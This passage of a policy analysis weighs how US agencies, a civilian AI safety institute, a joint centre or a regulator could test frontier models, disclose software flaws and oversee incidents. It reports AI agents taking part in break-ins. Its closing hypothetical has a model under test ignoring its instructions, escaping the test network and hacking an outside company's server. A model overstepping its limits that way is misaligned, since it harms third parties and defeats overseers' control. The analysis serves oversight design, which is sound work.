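Victims can also provide independent evidence. Hugging Face detected the July break-in before OpenAI recognised that its own agents had taken part. In the Medicare case the victim noticed nothing, so only the developer warned the Australian government.

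## Where do the roles conflict, and how could the work be divided?

The NSA tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses AI models in its own work, and collects software flaws that help it spy on other countries. A safety institute normally does only the testing. An agency that does all three may understand the models better, but it has reasons to prefer one test result to another, or to keep a result secret.

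### Secrecy and public warning

Under Executive Order 14409, the benchmark used to decide which models get special treatment is secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that nobody has to give Congress an unclassified summary of the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has no role, and freedom of information requests will not uncover the criteria or the scores. She expects that even many security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure will not learn what the threshold is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

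The main reason for secrecy, which Hickok herself gives, is that a published benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. The agencies could add that a test of hacking skill may produce a working attack, which criminals could use if they read about it before the software company issues a fix. The agencies can also privately warn the few people able to act, such as the developer and the software company.

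These are good reasons to hide the test questions and the attacks, but they are not reasons to hide every conclusion. The NSA could publish how many models it had examined, how many had passed the threshold and whether it had moved the threshold without helping an attacker much. An institute can also warn the people affected first and publish an account afterwards, as UK AISI did when its agents targeted a project on GitHub.

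Secrecy is even harder to defend when the danger is a model acting outside human control. If an agency warns the public about a terrorist cell, the members may flee and work out who informed on them, but with an AI agent there is usually no informant to protect. Potential victims also need the warning more, because they cannot guess that they are targets. Services Australia, for example, had no reason to expect that an American company's test would reach its files. Publishing the details still requires some care, because future models may train on them.

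### Testing models while wanting to use them

Anthropic wanted to stop the US government from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. The government then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which lets the Defense Department stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

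The NSA belongs to that department, but in April it was using Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos Preview, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). CISA, the civilian agency that helps hospitals and power companies defend themselves, did not have the model. Anthropic had given it to more than 40 organisations and briefed CISA on it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but Axios could not establish why CISA had no access.

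On 12 June the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible security problem. Anthropic did not think the problem justified the order. It complied by switching the models off for all customers, according to AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). As a result, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One of them thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. An official told a journalist at The Economist that the NSA's red teams had also lost access.

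Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a judge in California, Rita Lin, struck one down as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

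The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also took into account times when the model had refused the government's requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those refusals. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the restrictions as binding in the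 meantime.

A safety tester sees a model's refusal of a dangerous request as a working safeguard, but the Defense Department treated refusals as a sign of an unreliable supplier. The department's concern is reasonable, because a commander who relies on a model needs to know that its maker will not restrict it during an operation. Users can also be good testers, because people who work with a model every day on real networks may find faults that a safety institute misses in a few weeks of testing.

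But a model that is reliable for its buyer can still be dangerous to everyone else, and an agency might hesitate to report a danger if doing so meant losing the tool. There is no public evidence that the NSA has changed an assessment for this reason. Developers' willingness to cooperate is a more immediate concern. The NSA is asking them to hand over unreleased models voluntarily while its parent department fights one of them in court. DiMolfetta reported that the agency's deputy director, discussing the testing programme in August, did not say which companies were taking part.

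### Keeping a software flaw or having it fixed

If the NSA finds an unknown flaw in a popular program, it can use the flaw to read a foreign government's messages, or it can tell the software company, which will fix the flaw for everyone, including that government. The US government makes this choice through the vulnerabilities equities process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

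Under the charter, an agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a review board. About ten departments and agencies sit on the board, including the CIA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury. The board considers how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying. If the members cannot agree, they vote. When the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency should tell the software's maker within seven working days if possible. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. The NSA runs the secretariat. A president could change the process without asking Congress.

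In the best-known failure, the NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, using a hacking tool called EternalBlue, before telling Microsoft in early 2017. Microsoft issued a fix in March, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen tool in April. In May the WannaCry attack, which the United States blamed on North Korea, used the tool to spread to more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

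The NSA's defenders reply that it discloses most of the flaws it finds. In 2015 the agency said it had disclosed 91% of those that had gone through its internal review. That figure doesn't show how serious the undisclosed flaws were, or how long the agency had used the others before disclosing them. The defenders also argue that using a flaw to watch a hostile hacking group may prevent more attacks than fixing it would. This is plausible but almost impossible for outsiders to check.

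AI may weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. Researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that other people discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw has a 25% chance of becoming public within five years. If AI models made flaws much easier to find and the rate rose to, say, 30% a year, the chance would be 83%. Both figures understate the danger, because a hostile state that found the same flaw would keep it secret.

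A board designed to discuss flaws one by one would also struggle if an AI model found hundreds in a week. It is unclear what happens to a flaw that a company's model finds during an NSA test, because the charter lets agreements with private partners limit what the government discloses. The June executive order provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes, but the Congressional Research Service lists the NSA among the four bodies responsible for forming it, so an agency that exploits flaws will help run the scheme for repairing them. Developers could avoid much of the problem by reporting each flaw to the software company themselves, as OpenAI did with JFrog in July, because an agency would then have no chance to keep the flaw for its own use.

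### Political pressure on the assessors

Jay Clayton now has two jobs that governments usually separate. As Director of National Intelligence, he oversees the analysts who assess threats from AI. He also heads the Super Intelligence Force, where he leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). The Force's task is to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI, according to Trump's announcement (reproduced in AFP, *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). An analyst who concluded that American models were now more dangerous than Chinese ones would be undermining her own boss's policy.

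At its first meeting, the Force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It left the study of AI's risks to the president's council of science advisers, which will consult Nobel laureates among others, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. David Sacks, who has argued for moving quickly in the race with China, leads the council.

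American intelligence standards require analysts to work independently of political considerations, and an ombudsman hears complaints about bias, but neither guarantees anyone's job. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the two officials who led the National Intelligence Council. A few weeks earlier the council had contradicted a claim that Trump was using to justify deportations. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

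Civilian assessors are no safer from political pressure. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. CAISI, which no law protects, stopped publishing its assessments in 2026, apparently on White House orders. Moving AI testing from the NSA to a civilian institute would therefore not protect it unless Congress also gave the institute a legal basis and a duty to publish. A fixed term for the institute's director would also help.

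### The case for a security lead

Despite these conflicts, there are good reasons to put an intelligence agency in charge. One is that it already employs people with security clearances. According to MeriTalk, Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the bill to make NSA reviews compulsory, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews. Another reason is that the agency knows about adversaries and can use that knowledge to judge whether a model solves a problem that a real attacker has.

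Intelligence agencies also have experience guarding dangerous things. Thorough tests may require a copy of the model's weights, which foreign spies would want to steal. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* warns that neither AI laboratories nor existing data centres are secure enough to stop a determined state, and that a secure facility for CAISI would take a long time to build. The NSA, by contrast, has run classified networks for decades. This advantage may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours.

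The agencies also have influence, which matters because a warning is useless if nobody in power reads it. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the president's daily briefing, whereas CAISI lost two directors in 2026. But governments can give a civilian institute influence if they want to. For example, UK AISI's letter about loss of control reached the prime minister.

These advantages matter much less for loss of control than for cyber-attacks and nuclear weapons.

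### Four ways to divide the work

Security agencies lead the current American system for the most advanced cyber models. The Federation of American Scientists' October proposal would keep them in charge but add an outside check. The Defense Department would appoint some federally funded research and development centres, which universities, non-profits and companies run for federal agencies, to assess the evaluation standards. Cleared officials would still make the final decisions. The Federation suggests four centres, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and argues that they have no stake in the result because they take no money from AI developers.

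The four suggested centres do, however, take government money. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each such centre must have a long-term relationship with its sponsoring agency. Supporters believe this helps the centres recruit experts and give objective advice. But the Defense Department sponsors all four, and the NSA is the main sponsor of the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They would be good at finding technical mistakes in the NSA's benchmark but badly placed to criticise the agency's policy publicly.

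The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", the companies that get early access to powerful models. Currently, a bank that is left out cannot tell whether it failed a test or lacked political connections in Washington. NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the secret benchmark, so this reform would be easier than the outside check.

An institute-led system would need a much stronger CAISI. The memo on a new national center proposes a "CAISI+" with an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million, roughly 7 to 15 times CAISI's current budget, plus $155 million to $275 million in setup costs. For its most sensitive tests, the memo suggests a secure computer with 128 to 512 advanced chips, cut off from the internet. The computer could be this small because evaluating a model takes far less computing than training one. The institute's director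 could contribute to the president's daily briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. The government would also study whether CAISI+ needed the power to demand documents, which the board that investigates American air crashes already has.

Other proposals take a similar approach, including Jay Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law. Senator Mark Warner proposes a testing process led by NIST, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI has also called for a stronger CAISI. Its support is useful because it knows the institute's work, but a developer may also prefer an examiner that cannot fine it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department that could compete with AI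 companies for staff.

In a joint centre, testers and intelligence analysts would write assessments together. MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre is the nearest example, and the TRAINS taskforce did some of this in the United States. A joint centre can combine facts that mean little separately. But it may adopt its strictest member's secrecy rules, and a single agreed paper can hide a serious disagreement. House Republicans have proposed a narrower body, a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* explains that the board could not enforce rules and that its findings would not make anyone legally liable. Engineers might therefore speak to it more freely than to a prosecutor.

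A regulator could compel companies to cooperate and call on the agencies and the institute for expertise. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, comes closest to this in the United States. It would require incident reports and audits by licensed private verifiers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, this term means a present or impending danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.

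A power over internal use would close the largest gap in the EU's law, but the office exercising it might be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the office would have fewer resources than an earlier draft of the bill would have given CAISI. The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model might need less computing than that and fall outside the law.

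The AI Kill Switch Act would give similar powers to the Department of Homeland Security, which would have to consult intelligence officials before ordering a shutdown. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. That break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

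| Design | Closest American proposal | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-led | Executive Order 14409; American AI Security Act | Secret knowledge and secure systems | The tester also uses models and exploits flaws |
| Institute-led | CAISI+; Obernolte's CAISI bill | Repeatable tests that it can publish | Depends on companies' consent and on others for secrets |
| Joint centre | No close equivalent; TRAINS did part of the work | Combines evidence from tests and spying | Disagreements and warnings may stay secret |
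| Regulator supported by both | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act | Can demand records and stop a model | Depends on narrow legal definitions and scarce experts |

Congress may change all of these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. It also reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Trump, who has resisted compulsory rules, could veto any bill that passes.

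### Checking secret work

Some tests would stay secret under any of these designs, and someone other than the testers should be able to inspect those tests. In the United States, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees can question officials behind closed doors, read secret documents and help set the agencies' budgets. But they might be slow to notice a problem with an AI benchmark, because few of their members or staff have evaluated a model.

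Warner's remark about Mythos and the classified systems illustrates the difficulty. Defense One reports that an unnamed official later claimed Warner had misunderstood the head of the NSA. A written account of the test, which the committee's staff could have checked with the testers, would have made the dispute easier to settle.

Inspectors general work inside departments and agencies but also report to Congress. They can demand internal records and hear complaints from staff. If an intelligence employee raises an "urgent concern", the inspector general has 14 days to judge whether it is credible, and the Director or agency head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. An NSA tester who thought her superiors had hidden a dangerous result could use this route. But it can fail. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld a complaint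 about President Trump that the inspector general had found credible. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

Inspectors general are better at finding out whether officials followed the rules than whether a test measures what it should. Outside scientists with clearances could check the test. They could run the secret benchmark on older models whose abilities are well known and see whether it ranks them sensibly. They could also re-mark a sample of answers without seeing the original marks. They could then publish a short statement on whether the benchmark worked, without revealing any of its questions. The CAISI+ memo proposes something similar for its institute, with a GAO review after three years and a National Academies study of the institute's scientific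 rigour.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model on a hacking task. The model finds a serious flaw in a program that thousands of companies use to share files. It has been told to stay inside the test network, but it uses the flaw to break into an outside company's server and look for hints. The developer notices two days later.

If the security agencies lead, the developer may tell the NSA, but it doesn't have to. The NSA could search its intelligence for signs that foreign hackers already know about the flaw, which no institute could do. The NSA might also want to keep the flaw secret, and the review board might let it. The benchmark measures hacking skill, so a tester could record the break-in as a high score and never ask why the model disobeyed. The NSA could not order the developer to stop using the model. Gottheimer's bill would change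 this only when the developer wanted to release the model.

A safety institute would pay more attention to the disobedience. If the developer shared the model, testers could repeat the task with clearer instructions, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, and see whether the model still broke out. They would urge the developer to tell the software company about the flaw, and could publish an account after it was fixed. But they might not know that a foreign intelligence service was already exploiting the flaw, so they could give the software company the usual 90 days to fix it when its customers needed a warning that week. The institute also wouldn't learn about the incident if the developer decided not to report it.

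The joint centre would be best at recognising the urgency, because its analysts could connect the flaw with the foreign attacks. Its testers and intelligence officers might then disagree about whether to disclose it. If the intelligence officers won, secrecy rules could stop the institute's staff from warning the software company. The centre would still have no power over the developer.

A regulator could require the developer to report both the flaw and the break-in within a few days. It could ask the NSA who else was using the flaw, ask the institute to study the model, and suspend the model's internal use while they worked. How well this went would depend on the law's wording. The Kill Switch Act would probably not apply, for the same reasons as with Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act might, because one flaw in common software can easily cause over $1 billion in damage. The US government estimated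 that the NotPetya attack of 2017, which also used EternalBlue, cost about $10 billion. If the model had broken out through an obscure flaw that threatened nobody else, the regulator would struggle to show an imminent catastrophe, even though the model's disobedience would be just as worrying.

| Design | Who learns of the flaw | Who studies the disobedience | Who can stop the model | Likely failure |
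|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-led | The NSA, if told | Perhaps nobody | The developer | The government keeps the flaw |
| Institute-led | The institute, if told | The institute | The developer | Nobody knows that spies are using the flaw |
| Joint centre | Testers and intelligence officers, if told | The institute's staff at the centre | The developer | Secrecy rules block the warning |
| Regulator supported by both | The regulator, then the others | The institute, at the regulator's request | The developer or the regulator | The incident falls outside the legal definition |

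In all four versions, the developer noticed the break-in within two days, much sooner than OpenAI did in the Medicare case. A regulator could require developers to monitor their test runs and could inspect the logs without waiting for a report, while the other three bodies could only request monitoring and access to the logs.
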